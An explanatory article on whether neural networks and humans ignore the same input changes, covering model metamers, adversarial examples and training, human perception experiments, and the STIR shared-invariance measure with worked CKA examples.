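# Measuring whether neural networks and humans ignore the same changes to an input

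## What does it mean for a network to ignore a change in its input?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training sets those weights from examples, so that an input such as a photograph yields an output such as the name of the object in it. Two different photographs can yield the same output, and they can also produce the same numbers inside the network. A change to the input that does not alter these internal numbers is called an invariance of the network. People have invariances too. For example, a listener recognises the same word when two different people say it. Researchers working between computer vision and the science of perception study whether the changes that make no difference to a network also make no difference to a person. This comparison matters for robustness, which means working reliably when inputs vary. A robust network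 has to respond the same way under changes that do not matter, and researchers have mostly used human perception as the standard for deciding which changes those are.

### Layers, representations and metamers

A network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, write the network as a composition, F = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1, in which f_1 acts first and f_L last. The numbers that a layer produces are its activations, and the full vector of activations for a given input is the input's representation at that layer. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, use "representation" only for the second-to-last layer, whose activations the final layer uses to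 determine the class by a linear rule. The broader definition is more useful for comparing networks with people because the results differ between layers.

Let m stand for the network up to some chosen layer, so that m(x) is the representation of the input x. The network is invariant to the change from x to x′ if m(x′) = m(x). Exact equality is hard to achieve in practice, so Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, relax the condition to

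‖m(x′) − m(x)‖ / ‖m(x)‖ ≤ δ

where the double bars give the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A δ of 0.05, for instance, allows the two representations to differ by a vector 5% as long as the original one. Nothing in the formula settles how small δ has to be. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, dealt with this by comparison. They accepted a match only if it was much closer than the match between random pairs of training examples, on three separate measures, and only if the network also gave both inputs the same class.

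A model metamer of x is an input x′ that differs from x but has nearly the same representation at the chosen layer. The name comes from the study of human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that an observer cannot tell apart. Nanda and colleagues call a model metamer an "identically represented input". A model metamer doesn't have to look like x to a person. One made from an early layer is usually close to a copy of x, while one made from a late layer can look like static.

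### Why a classifier has to discard information

A typical image classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel (150,528 numbers in total), and assigns it to one of 1,000 categories. With so few categories, an enormous number of pictures must share each one. They also should, because a classifier needs to recognise an object despite changes in pose and lighting. Jacobsen and colleagues point to two common operations that discard information. Subsampling keeps only some of the values in a layer. The rectifier, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so −3 and −5 both become 0 and no later computation can recover the difference.

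That loss is permanent in a feedforward network, where each layer receives its input only from earlier ones. If x and x′ have the same representation at layer i, then layer i + 1 receives the same list of numbers both times. Because the layer is a fixed function, it produces the same result both times, and so does every later layer through to the output. Invariance can therefore stay the same or grow with depth, as Feather and colleagues note, but it cannot shrink. Two inputs that have the same representation at a late layer generally still differ at earlier ones.

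Many networks have residual connections, which carry a copy of earlier values around a group of layers and add it back in afterwards. A match inside one branch doesn't guarantee a match in later layers, so Feather and colleagues matched representations only at points where all the branches had rejoined. Even there, the guarantee holds only if the match is exact. A small difference at one layer can grow at the next, which is how a tiny change to the pixels can alter a decision, so the check on the final class is still needed.

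A network can also wait until its final decision to discard information. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can be run backwards, so the original picture can always be recovered from the last full layer. That layer holds as many numbers as the picture does, and the classifier uses only 1,000 of them. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network's top prediction was wrong 29.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18, a standard network. The decision itself has to discard information, but the hidden layers evidently don't have to for the network to be accurate.

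### Invariance is one part of robustness

Nanda and colleagues split robustness into two requirements, that outputs be correct and that they stay consistent when the input changes in irrelevant ways. Invariance concerns only consistency, so a network that returned the same vector for every input would be perfectly invariant but unable to recognise anything. At the opposite extreme, a network that copies its input ignores no changes. Its metamers are the original pictures, and people recognise all of them. Feather and colleagues cite this as a reason not to conclude much from a network passing their test.

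Invariance to irrelevant changes is thus not sufficient for robustness. Nanda and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that it is necessary, but strictly, it is necessary only in the output. A classifier is not robust if its answer changes when nothing relevant has changed. Its hidden activations may still differ, as in the reversible network, provided the final step removes the difference.

### Two ways to differ from a person

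Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph to show how a network and a person can ignore different changes. One copy has random noise too faint for a person to notice, and the other has a pineapple in place of the bird, which a person does notice. A network can go wrong on either copy, by changing its answer because of the noise or by still answering "goldfinch" for the pineapple.

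An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network's decision changes but a person's does not. An algorithm usually selects the noise to push the network towards an error, rather than adding it at random. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) credits Szegedy and coworkers with showing that imperceptible noise could change a network's prediction to any class they wanted.

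The opposite failure is a model metamer that looks wrong, such as a picture of a pineapple, or of nothing recognizable, that has the representation of a goldfinch. Jacobsen and colleagues produced such pictures by running their reversible network backwards on the 1,000 numbers its classifier reads, taken from one image, and all the remaining numbers, taken from another. The pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. A gradient search on ResNet152, an ordinary network, found the same failure, so the reversible design was not the cause. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, note that a metamer can have a very large change in the input with almost none in the activations, whereas in an adversarial example a small change in the input produces a large one in the output.

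A single picture can show both failures. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a method by Sabour and coworkers for altering a picture so that it looks the same but its hidden activations resemble those of a picture from another class. Suppose someone alters the goldfinch this way, using a photograph of a pineapple as the target, and the network answers "pineapple". The result is an adversarial example when compared with the original goldfinch, because a person sees no difference but the network's answer has changed, and a metamer that looks wrong when compared with the pineapple photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues observe that the difference between the two failures lies in the picture chosen for comparison.

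### Why curing one fault need not cure the other

Most work on adversarial examples needs a definition of "a change that a person ignores" that is precise enough for a computer to use. The usual one is the norm ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. This can be the straight-line distance between the two inputs' pixel values (the ℓ2 norm) or the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ℓ∞ balls to stand for perceptual similarity and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

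They also gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss L, a measure of error, on the training pictures. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes, δ is now a change to the picture x, and y is the correct label. In practice, an algorithm searches the ball around each training picture for a version with a high loss, and the next adjustment of the weights lowers the loss on that version. The two steps alternate throughout training. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

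The noisy copy of the goldfinch photograph and the pineapple image both lie at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original, so any ball around the original that contains one contains the other. A network that gives the same answer throughout such a ball will call the pineapple a goldfinch. A smaller ball excludes the pineapple, but its guarantee no longer covers the noisy copy. Tramèr and colleagues prove more generally that no radius removes both faults when closeness in numerical distance doesn't match closeness in human labels.

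They then measured the effect on MNIST, with 40 people as judges. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit. The test included a network proven to classify at least 87% of the test set correctly under any change of that size. Its answers matched the judges' on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is sound, and the network's answers did stay stable, but the proof defines the correct label as the one the digit had before the edit.

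Adversarial training had the same drawback. On edits of size at most 0.3 that changed the judges' answer, an ordinary network agreed with the new label in 33% of cases and an adversarially trained one in none. Those percentages come from few images, because only 21 of 100 automatic edits of that size changed the judges' answer. The evidence is stronger across a range of networks, where those trained on larger balls tended to agree with the judges less often.

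Adversarial training can make a network's decisions too insensitive to bounded changes and still bring its internal representations closer to human perception. Engstrom and colleagues found it easy to construct pairs of pictures that look entirely different but have nearly the same representation in an ordinary network. In adversarially trained networks, pictures with matching representations looked alike. Tramèr and colleagues see no contradiction with their own result, which concerns the final decision under bounded changes and implies nothing about hidden layers.

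A network's resistance to adversarial examples is a poor guide to whether people can recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though not as easy as natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, however, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31, not statistically significant). They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. One smoothed its signals before subsampling, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the smoothed version's metamers much more often. Such differences are possible because adversarial robustness requires a network to give the same class to pictures that look the same to a person, but does not require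 a person to give the same class to pictures that the network represents identically.

### Open networks and closed brains

A researcher with a copy of a network can read every activation. Because the layers are differentiable, a computer can also calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect each activation. Researchers generate model metamers by starting from noise and using these calculations to adjust the pixels until the network's representation of the image matches its representation of a chosen photograph.

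Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, list the lack of access to representations in the brain first among the obstacles to measuring shared invariance. Experimenters therefore test people through behaviour, by asking them to name what they see or hear, or to pick which of two pictures a third one resembles. For the same reason, they typically work in one direction, computing changes that the network ignores and then testing whether people ignore them too.

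How strict the test is depends on the question people are given. In the classical test for human metamers, people judge whether two stimuli are indistinguishable. Feather and colleagues considered this too strict for a network with a single task, since a person can use any difference to tell two pictures apart, including differences with no bearing on what the object is. A network that rightly ignores the pose of a bird would fail. Feather and colleagues therefore asked people to classify the metamers instead. Failure on this easier test is still informative, because someone who cannot recognise a metamer as a goldfinch could certainly tell it from the goldfinch photograph, so the network would have failed the stricter test too.

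## Which changes should a network ignore, and why are humans the usual reference?

A robustness test needs a set of changes that should make no difference to the network. Researchers have defined this set using a numerical distance, a list of transformations such as blur or rotation, or experiments that measure how much change people tolerate. All three methods rely on human judgement, though Nanda and colleagues observe that researchers often don't say so. In their terms, the reference model is the system whose invariances define which changes are irrelevant, usually a human, and the target model is the network under test.

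### Why the standard is usually human

Some tasks have correct answers that don't depend on human judgement. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 10. A point's class depends only on its distance from the centre, so a formula defines which changes the network should ignore (rotations about the centre) and which it should not (moves from one radius to the other). The network reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions, a mistake that can be identified from the formula alone.

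Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, which arithmetic can settle but people in a hurry would probably judge poorly. Photographs have no such standard for the correct label. If someone adds a pattern to a photograph of a cat, the result probably no longer corresponds to any physical scene, so its real class is hard to determine. Elsayed and colleagues therefore adopt the convention that the correct label is the one people gave the original photograph, and that small changes to the photograph don't change it.

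The same convention lies behind the norm ball. Tramèr and colleagues represent human judgement by a function O, the "oracle", which gives every picture either a label or a verdict that it has none. Starting from a picture x that the classifier f labels correctly, the usual definition of an adversarial example x* has two conditions:

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Neither includes the oracle, which enters through the further assumption that O(x*) = O(x) for every x* within distance ε of x. The hand-edited digits described earlier show that this assumption can fail.

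Humans are also a practical reference for software that takes over tasks people normally do, such as driving. For vision software of this kind, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) treats human performance as the minimum to expect, so a change to the input that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the software's either.

### Why distance in pixels is a poor proxy

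Pixel distance can differ greatly from the difference people see. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white bar, 20 pixels tall and 3 wide, on a black background, with black as 0 and white as 1. A person would hardly notice if the bar moved one pixel to the right, but the move turns 20 white pixels black on its left side and 20 black pixels white on its right. These 40 changes of size 1 give an ℓ2 distance of √40, or about 6.3. The largest change to any single pixel is 1, the maximum possible.

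Tramèr and colleagues turn a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the ℓ2 distance is at most √20, or about 4.5. By this measure, the edited digit is closer to the original 3 than the shifted bar is to the original 1. Changing the background of the 1 from black to a dark grey of 0.2 also produces a larger distance (about 5.4, for an image of 28 by 28 pixels), although people would still read the digit as a 1.

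Small colour photographs have the same problem. A common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to about 3% of its range. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. If the picture contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, moving that edge sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by their full range of 1, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 9.8. The shift is therefore far outside the attacker's limit, even though it is practically harmless.

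One remedy would be a distance that agrees with human labels, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same human label than to any picture with a different one. With such a distance, a classifier could keep one labelled example of each class and assign any new picture the label of the nearest example. The example with the right label is always the nearest, so this classifier would never make a mistake, and there would be no need to train a network.

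Researchers have to use imperfect distances, and a small radius reduces the resulting errors but does not eliminate them. The radius at which human labels begin to change also depends on which change the attacker chooses. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Co and coworkers in which a perturbation of 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size had no meaning to a viewer. A test with random noise would therefore overestimate the radius within which human labels stay the same.

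### What a network learns from a ball that is too large

Training on too large a ball makes a network miss edits that change the true label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported this weakness, and Tramèr and colleagues later tested it with hand-edited digits. They also used an automatic attack designed to change as few pixels as possible.

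The attack starts from a test digit, say an 8, and searches for the most similar training image of another digit, allowing small shifts and rotations to line the two up. It computes the difference between them and groups the differing pixels into clusters. It then adds different subsets of these clusters to the original to find the smallest edit that makes the 8 look like a different digit. For 55 of 100 test digits, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The successful edits changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

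An ordinary network agreed with the judges on 80% of the successful edits. Two networks that strongly resist changes to a small number of pixels agreed on 38% and 47%. All the judges gave the same label to 98 of 100 unedited images of digits, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the gap.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the network with a mathematical guarantee on 100 automatic edits of up to 0.4, including those that didn't change the judges' labels. The network's answers matched the original labels in 96% of cases and the judges' labels in 63%. On a benchmark that keeps the original labels, its accuracy would be recorded as 96%.

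A network can learn to be this insensitive without losing accuracy on ordinary digits because MNIST images are nearly black and white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes any change of up to 0.4. A background pixel raised to 0.4 returns to 0, and a stroke pixel lowered to 0.6 returns to 1. A network that in effect rounds its input would give the same answer throughout the ball, but a person sees the grey strokes in the edited image and may read them as part of a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues give a related example, the number of pixels brighter than one half. This number helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8 and doesn't change under edits of this size, but people don't use it to recognise an 8.

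Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage such shortcuts by adding small rotations and translations during training. The resulting networks agreed with the judges more often. Those trained against large perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended network, so adding a few correct invariances did not fix the wrong ones learned from those perturbations.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST, an unusually simple dataset, because it was the only one on which networks had achieved robustness to large perturbations. They expected the problem to appear on natural images once robust training improved. For CIFAR-10, they pointed to defences that already aimed for robustness within a radius of 32/255, even though Sharif and colleagues had reliably fooled human labellers with smaller changes, of 25/255.

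### Lists of corruptions and transformations

A list of named transformations avoids some of these problems. The list can include a one-pixel shift, fog or frost, however large the numerical distance between the original image and the changed one. ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 19 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five preset strengths each. Other researchers have tested networks on rotated and shifted pictures.

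Whoever compiles the list of transformations decides which changes preserve the label. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, assume in their attack that small rotations and shifts don't change a digit's identity. The rotations have to be small because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Each transformation therefore needs a limit on its strength, and a list with preset strengths sets one whether or not anyone tested it on people.

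Hu and colleagues note that brightening a dark photograph makes the objects in it easier to see, while brightening an already bright one makes them harder to see. The same brightness setting may therefore be harmless for one photograph and destroy the information in another.

### Measuring how much change people tolerate

Hu and colleagues replaced preset transformation strengths with limits measured on people. They began with 50 transformations from two existing collections and used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to select the 45 that could cause problems in the real world. Of these, 31 could vary continuously in strength. The team kept one for each kind of hazard, which left eight: changes to the colour channels, contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

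To put these on a common scale, they defined a visual change score Δ_v from two existing measures of image quality. One of them, VSNR, returns infinity when a change is invisible. The other, VIF, equals 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original, falls towards 0 as the quality drops, and exceeds 1 when the alteration improves the picture. The score is

Δ_v = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1, and Δ_v = 1 − VIF otherwise

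About 2,000 people took part through an online labour platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and the participant had to say whether it contained a car. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged every picture. The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δ_v and looked for the level at which human accuracy on the altered photographs fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

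The limits varied widely across types of change. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy held up to a Δ_v of 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.77 for contrast, but only 0.48 for colour jitter. The limits also varied between datasets, with JPEG compression reaching 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Repeating the estimate with random subsets of ImageNet gave similar results, so the limits seem reusable for new pictures of the same kind, though not for a different dataset.

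The preset strengths of ImageNet-C exceeded these limits for brightness and fell short of them for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. As a result, a network can lose points for failing on brightened pictures that people cannot recognize either, and the benchmark omits stronger noise, blur and frost that people handle without difficulty.

Using the measured ranges changed how the networks ranked. One CIFAR-10 network ranked first of seven on the existing benchmark for JPEG compression but fifth when Hu and colleagues compared its accuracy before and after changes within the human range. None of the 13 networks they tested met their requirements with 95% confidence, though some fell short by very little. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% accuracy at telling cars from other things when the researchers added Gaussian noise. Recognising cars is an easy task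 with two possible answers, so the gaps might be larger on a harder one.

This method relies on human perception in its common scale, VIF, as well as in the final experiment. Hu and colleagues chose VIF partly because earlier research had found that it matched human opinions of image quality most closely. The scale is therefore an approximation of human perception, and two pictures with the same score may not be equally hard to recognise.

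The requirements also don't limit what else a network ignores. A classifier that answers "car" for every picture would pass both. On a test set with equal numbers of cars and other objects, it is right half the time both before and after the change, and its answers never vary, so only its poor accuracy would reveal the problem.

### Is "the human" a fixed reference?

Data from Hu and colleagues suggest that the human limit depends on how it is measured. Besides accuracy, they measured how often the label for an altered picture matched the label for its original. When they changed the contrast, accuracy held up to a Δ_v of 0.77, but this agreement began to fall at 0.28. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between viewers. It isn't obvious which of the two numbers should count as the human limit.

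Viewing time also affects which changes people ignore. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to fool networks would also mislead people who saw a picture only briefly. They attacked ten image classifiers at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the picture towards its edges, much as the human eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, enough to be visible on the screen.

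As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its overall strength but removes its alignment with the picture, so a difference between the two conditions cannot come from the amount of noise alone. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the adversarial perturbations influenced people's choices. They counted the original label as correct, assuming that a person with unlimited time would still give it, so the experiment uses unhurried people as the reference for hurried ones.

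*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same number of participants, class pairs and perturbation size. The research teams overlap, so this is probably the same experiment and not an independent confirmation. The adversarial pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval). When a separate group of 50 people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect might come from perturbations covering useful parts of the picture.

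Their later experiments dealt with this by using smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels, and a different question. In one of them, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph with no time limit. The researchers had altered one version to make networks classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. The original photograph showed neither. Participants said which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Their choices matched the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With perturbations of 2 levels, people chose the expected version 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations.

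The effect is reliable but weak. People also made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered picture, even with perturbations of 16 levels. They ignored most of these perturbations if ignoring a change means giving the picture the same name, but didn't ignore even the smallest if it means being unaffected in any measurable way.

Researchers dispute how much people and networks agree about such pictures. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines would give to a wide variety of adversarial images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović and coworkers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. It dropped to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images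 and the answer options. They suspected that people had made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

The two-version experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues partly addresses this criticism. Participants chose between two versions of the same photograph, and their choices changed with the question, so guessing from the photograph alone cannot explain the result. They may still have picked up on some simple feature of the perturbations.

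This matters for benchmarks because the standard norm balls can be too large for people to keep naming the pictures correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this is often the case on CIFAR-10. Their network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with changes of at most 8/255, which was the best result on that benchmark at the time. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, then classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had got wrong.

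On average, the people got about 64% of these attacked pictures right, about 25% lower than their score on the same pictures before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as still valid if at least two of the four raters named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, and the attack had often produced a clear picture of the wrong object. The other invalid pictures no longer showed anything recognisable.

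Removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on all the attacked pictures. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that people would correctly name the 7,371 pictures the network got right, and nobody tested them on those. The attack was aimed at the network, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well people would do against images designed to fool people.

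The study's weakest part is its sample of raters, as all three were members of the research team. GPT-4's vote also helped decide which pictures were valid. An image could pass because one unsure person and GPT-4 both named it correctly, so the "human" standard depends partly on a machine. The exact share of invalid pictures could easily change with more raters. The basic finding is harder to dismiss, since each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones.

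The result also shows that the amount of change people can tolerate depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and coworkers in which attacks on a network trained for robustness fooled people more easily than attacks on an ordinary network. A plausible reason is that a robust network relies more on features that people also use, so fooling it requires changing those features. If that is right, a radius that was safe for testing ordinary networks can become too large as networks improve, and some of the remaining errors on the benchmark will be due to wrong labels.

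### Letting another network be the reference

Nanda and colleagues propose letting any network, not just a human, serve as the reference. The irrelevant changes are then those that leave the reference network's representation nearly the same. Their measure, STIR, scores how well the target network's representation also stays the same under those changes. In principle the reference could still be a person, but in practice the method needs access to the reference's representations, which rules people out.

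Under this proposal, researchers do not have to choose a radius or compile a list of corruptions, and a fixed network always gives the same response to the same picture, whatever the viewing conditions. The proposal also makes the choice of reference explicit. Researchers still have to choose the tolerance for a match and the method for finding the altered pictures.

Nanda and colleagues imagine a future in which systems controlled by different networks interact, such as cars from different manufacturers. Two cars that ignore different changes might react differently to the same road, so comparing their networks would be useful even if neither car matches a human driver. The same comparison can also help check what happens when a developer replaces a network with an updated version.

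### Does a poor reference empty the word "robust"?

A network can be a terrible reference. The constant network mentioned earlier returns the same vector for every input, so using it as the reference makes every possible change irrelevant, and only a target that also ignores every change can fully pass. When the constant network is the target instead, it passes against any reference. Nanda and colleagues use this case to show that shared invariance depends on which network is the reference and which is the target.

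Real networks can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the reference is an ordinary network that treats a goldfinch and a patch of static as the same, which is the kind of mismatch Engstrom and colleagues found. A target that distinguishes them would score lower, so being "robust relative to this reference" would mean sharing its mistakes.

Nanda and colleagues still partly need an outside standard. They describe the invariances of adversarially trained networks as "superior" to those of ordinary ones, and they rank three networks by the quality of their invariances using accuracy under attacks within an ℓ2 ball. Using the norm ball to judge which invariances are better brings back the assumption about what people ignore.

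The objection to the word "robust" is therefore correct. Calling a network robust implies that it should ignore the changes it does ignore, and agreement with an arbitrary network cannot establish that. "Shared invariance" describes what the method measures more accurately, without implying that the reference is good or bad.

The measurement can still be useful, most clearly for model updates. Nanda and colleagues simulated a series of updates by training a network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000. As the training set grew, the shared invariance between each version and the one before it rose in both directions, then levelled off. The early updates therefore changed what the network ignored far more than the later ones did.

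A developer can learn this without knowing whether the old invariances were correct. Suppose the old version of a driving system wrongly ignored small stickers on road signs. An update that keeps this fault would score higher than one that fixes it. As with a regression test in software, the score shows whether behaviour has changed, and an engineer has to decide whether the change is an improvement. The score is evidence about safety only if someone has already checked the old version by other means, which for vision would normally involve people.

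When the old version is the reference, the test measures whether the new version still ignores the changes that the old one ignored. It could miss changes that only the new version ignores, because it uses only changes that the old version ignored. To look for these, the developer has to make the new version the reference and check whether the old version reacts to changes that the new one ignores.

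## How is shared invariance between two networks measured?

To check whether a new network (the target) ignores the same changes as an old one (the reference), a developer needs pairs of pictures that the reference network represents almost identically. An ordinary dataset is unlikely to contain many such pairs, so Nanda and colleagues generate them. Their measure, Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR), uses the reference network to make a model metamer of each picture in an ordinary set. The target network then processes both the original pictures and the metamers, and the score depends on how similar its two sets of representations are.

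### Making the metamers

The procedure for making the metamers is called representation inversion, and Nanda and colleagues take it from 2014 work by Mahendran and Vedaldi. Let m1 be the reference network, m2 the target network and x an ordinary picture. The computer starts from a picture x′ whose pixel values are random whole numbers from 0 to 255. It measures how far the reference's representation of x′ is from its representation of x:

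L(x′) = ‖m1(x′) − m1(x)‖

It then calculates the gradient ∇L, which states for every pixel how much this distance would change if the pixel's value rose slightly. Each pixel moves a small step in the direction that shortens the distance:

x′ ← x′ − α ∇L(x′)

Here α is the step size. Representation inversion uses the same kind of calculation as training a network, but it changes the picture instead of the weights. After many steps the two representations nearly match, and x′ is a metamer of x.

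For example, suppose an input consists of three numbers and the reference reads only the first. The original is (5, 5, 2) and the random start is (1, 8, 3). Changing the second or third number has no effect on the distance, so the gradient for both is zero and they keep their random values. The first number moves from 1 to 5, which gives (5, 8, 3). Image networks combine pixels in more complicated ways, but much of what the reference ignores still stays as it was in the random start.

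Different starting images lead to different metamers, but Nanda and colleagues found that randomly chosen ones gave fairly stable scores. Other researchers start from a photograph or add a penalty for unnatural pictures, and either choice can change the metamers considerably.

### Scoring the target

Let X be a set of n ordinary pictures and X′ the set of their metamers. The target computes a table of activations for each set, m2(X) and m2(X′), with one row per picture and one column per neuron. A similarity measure S turns the two tables into one number. The researchers repeat the procedure k times with new samples and take the average:

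STIR(m2 | m1, X, S) = (1/k) Σ S(m2(X), m2(X′))

The target stands before the bar and the reference after it. On the right-hand side, the reference matters only through the metamers in X′.

For S, Nanda and colleagues use linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing representations. Call the two tables Y and Z. The first step is to subtract from each column its own average, so that every column has a mean of zero. Then

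CKA(Y, Z) = ‖ZᵀY‖² / (‖YᵀY‖ ‖ZᵀZ‖)

where ZᵀY multiplies every column of Z with every column of Y, row by row, and adds up the products. The double bars here stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a table.

CKA can be understood more intuitively as a measure of how well two tables of similarities agree, one for Y and one for Z. Each entry in a table compares two pictures by multiplying their representations entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a large value if the representations point in the same direction. CKA equals 1 if the tables are the same apart from an overall scale, and 0 if no column of Y correlates with any column of Z. For example, if cats are more similar to dogs than to trucks in one table, a high score requires broadly the same pattern in the other.

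CKA doesn't change if you rotate or reflect one set of representations, reorder its neurons or multiply all its values by the same factor. Kornblith and colleagues wanted these properties because two networks can learn the same features in different neurons. They rejected measures that also ignore stretching in individual directions, because such measures can give the same result for any representation when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples.

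The researchers' software, *Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR)* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022), compares the second-to-last layers of two networks by default and returns a score for each direction. The method can also compare other layers, or two layers of the same network. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) uses STIR to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network on a new task. A low score indicates that the network has lost some of its earlier invariances if the old version is the reference, or gained new ones if the new version is.

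*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023), a study of language models, gives a formula for STIR that measures something different. It minimises ‖m1(x) − m2(x′)‖, so the altered input x′ goes through the target model instead of the reference. Taken literally, this finds an x′ whose representation in the target matches that of x in the reference, but the reference may still distinguish x′ from x. The formula may be a misprint.

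### An example with three numbers

Suppose again that every input has three numbers. Network A copies the first two, and network B copies only the first. In the dataset, the first two numbers are always equal. For example, the first might record whether a picture shows a car's wheels and the second whether it shows the car's windscreen, if the two always appeared together.

Four inputs have 1, 1, −1 and −1 as their first numbers. A represents them as (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1), and B represents them as 1, 1, −1 and −1. All the columns already have a mean of zero. The dot product of B's column with each of A's two columns is 4, so the CKA numerator is 4² + 4² = 32. The denominator's two terms are 8 for A and 4 for B. CKA is therefore 32/(8 × 4) = 1, the highest possible score, although B ignores the second number of each input and A does not.

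With A as the reference, a metamer has to keep the first two numbers and can change only the third. B copies the first number, so its representations stay the same and STIR(B | A) is 1.

With B as the reference, a metamer only has to keep the first number. Suppose the second number becomes 1, −1, 1 and −1 for the four inputs, which keeps its variance the same but makes it uncorrelated with the first. A now represents the inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The numerator is again 32, and the denominator is the product of 8 for the original inputs and √32 (about 5.66) for the metamers. STIR(A | B) is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71.

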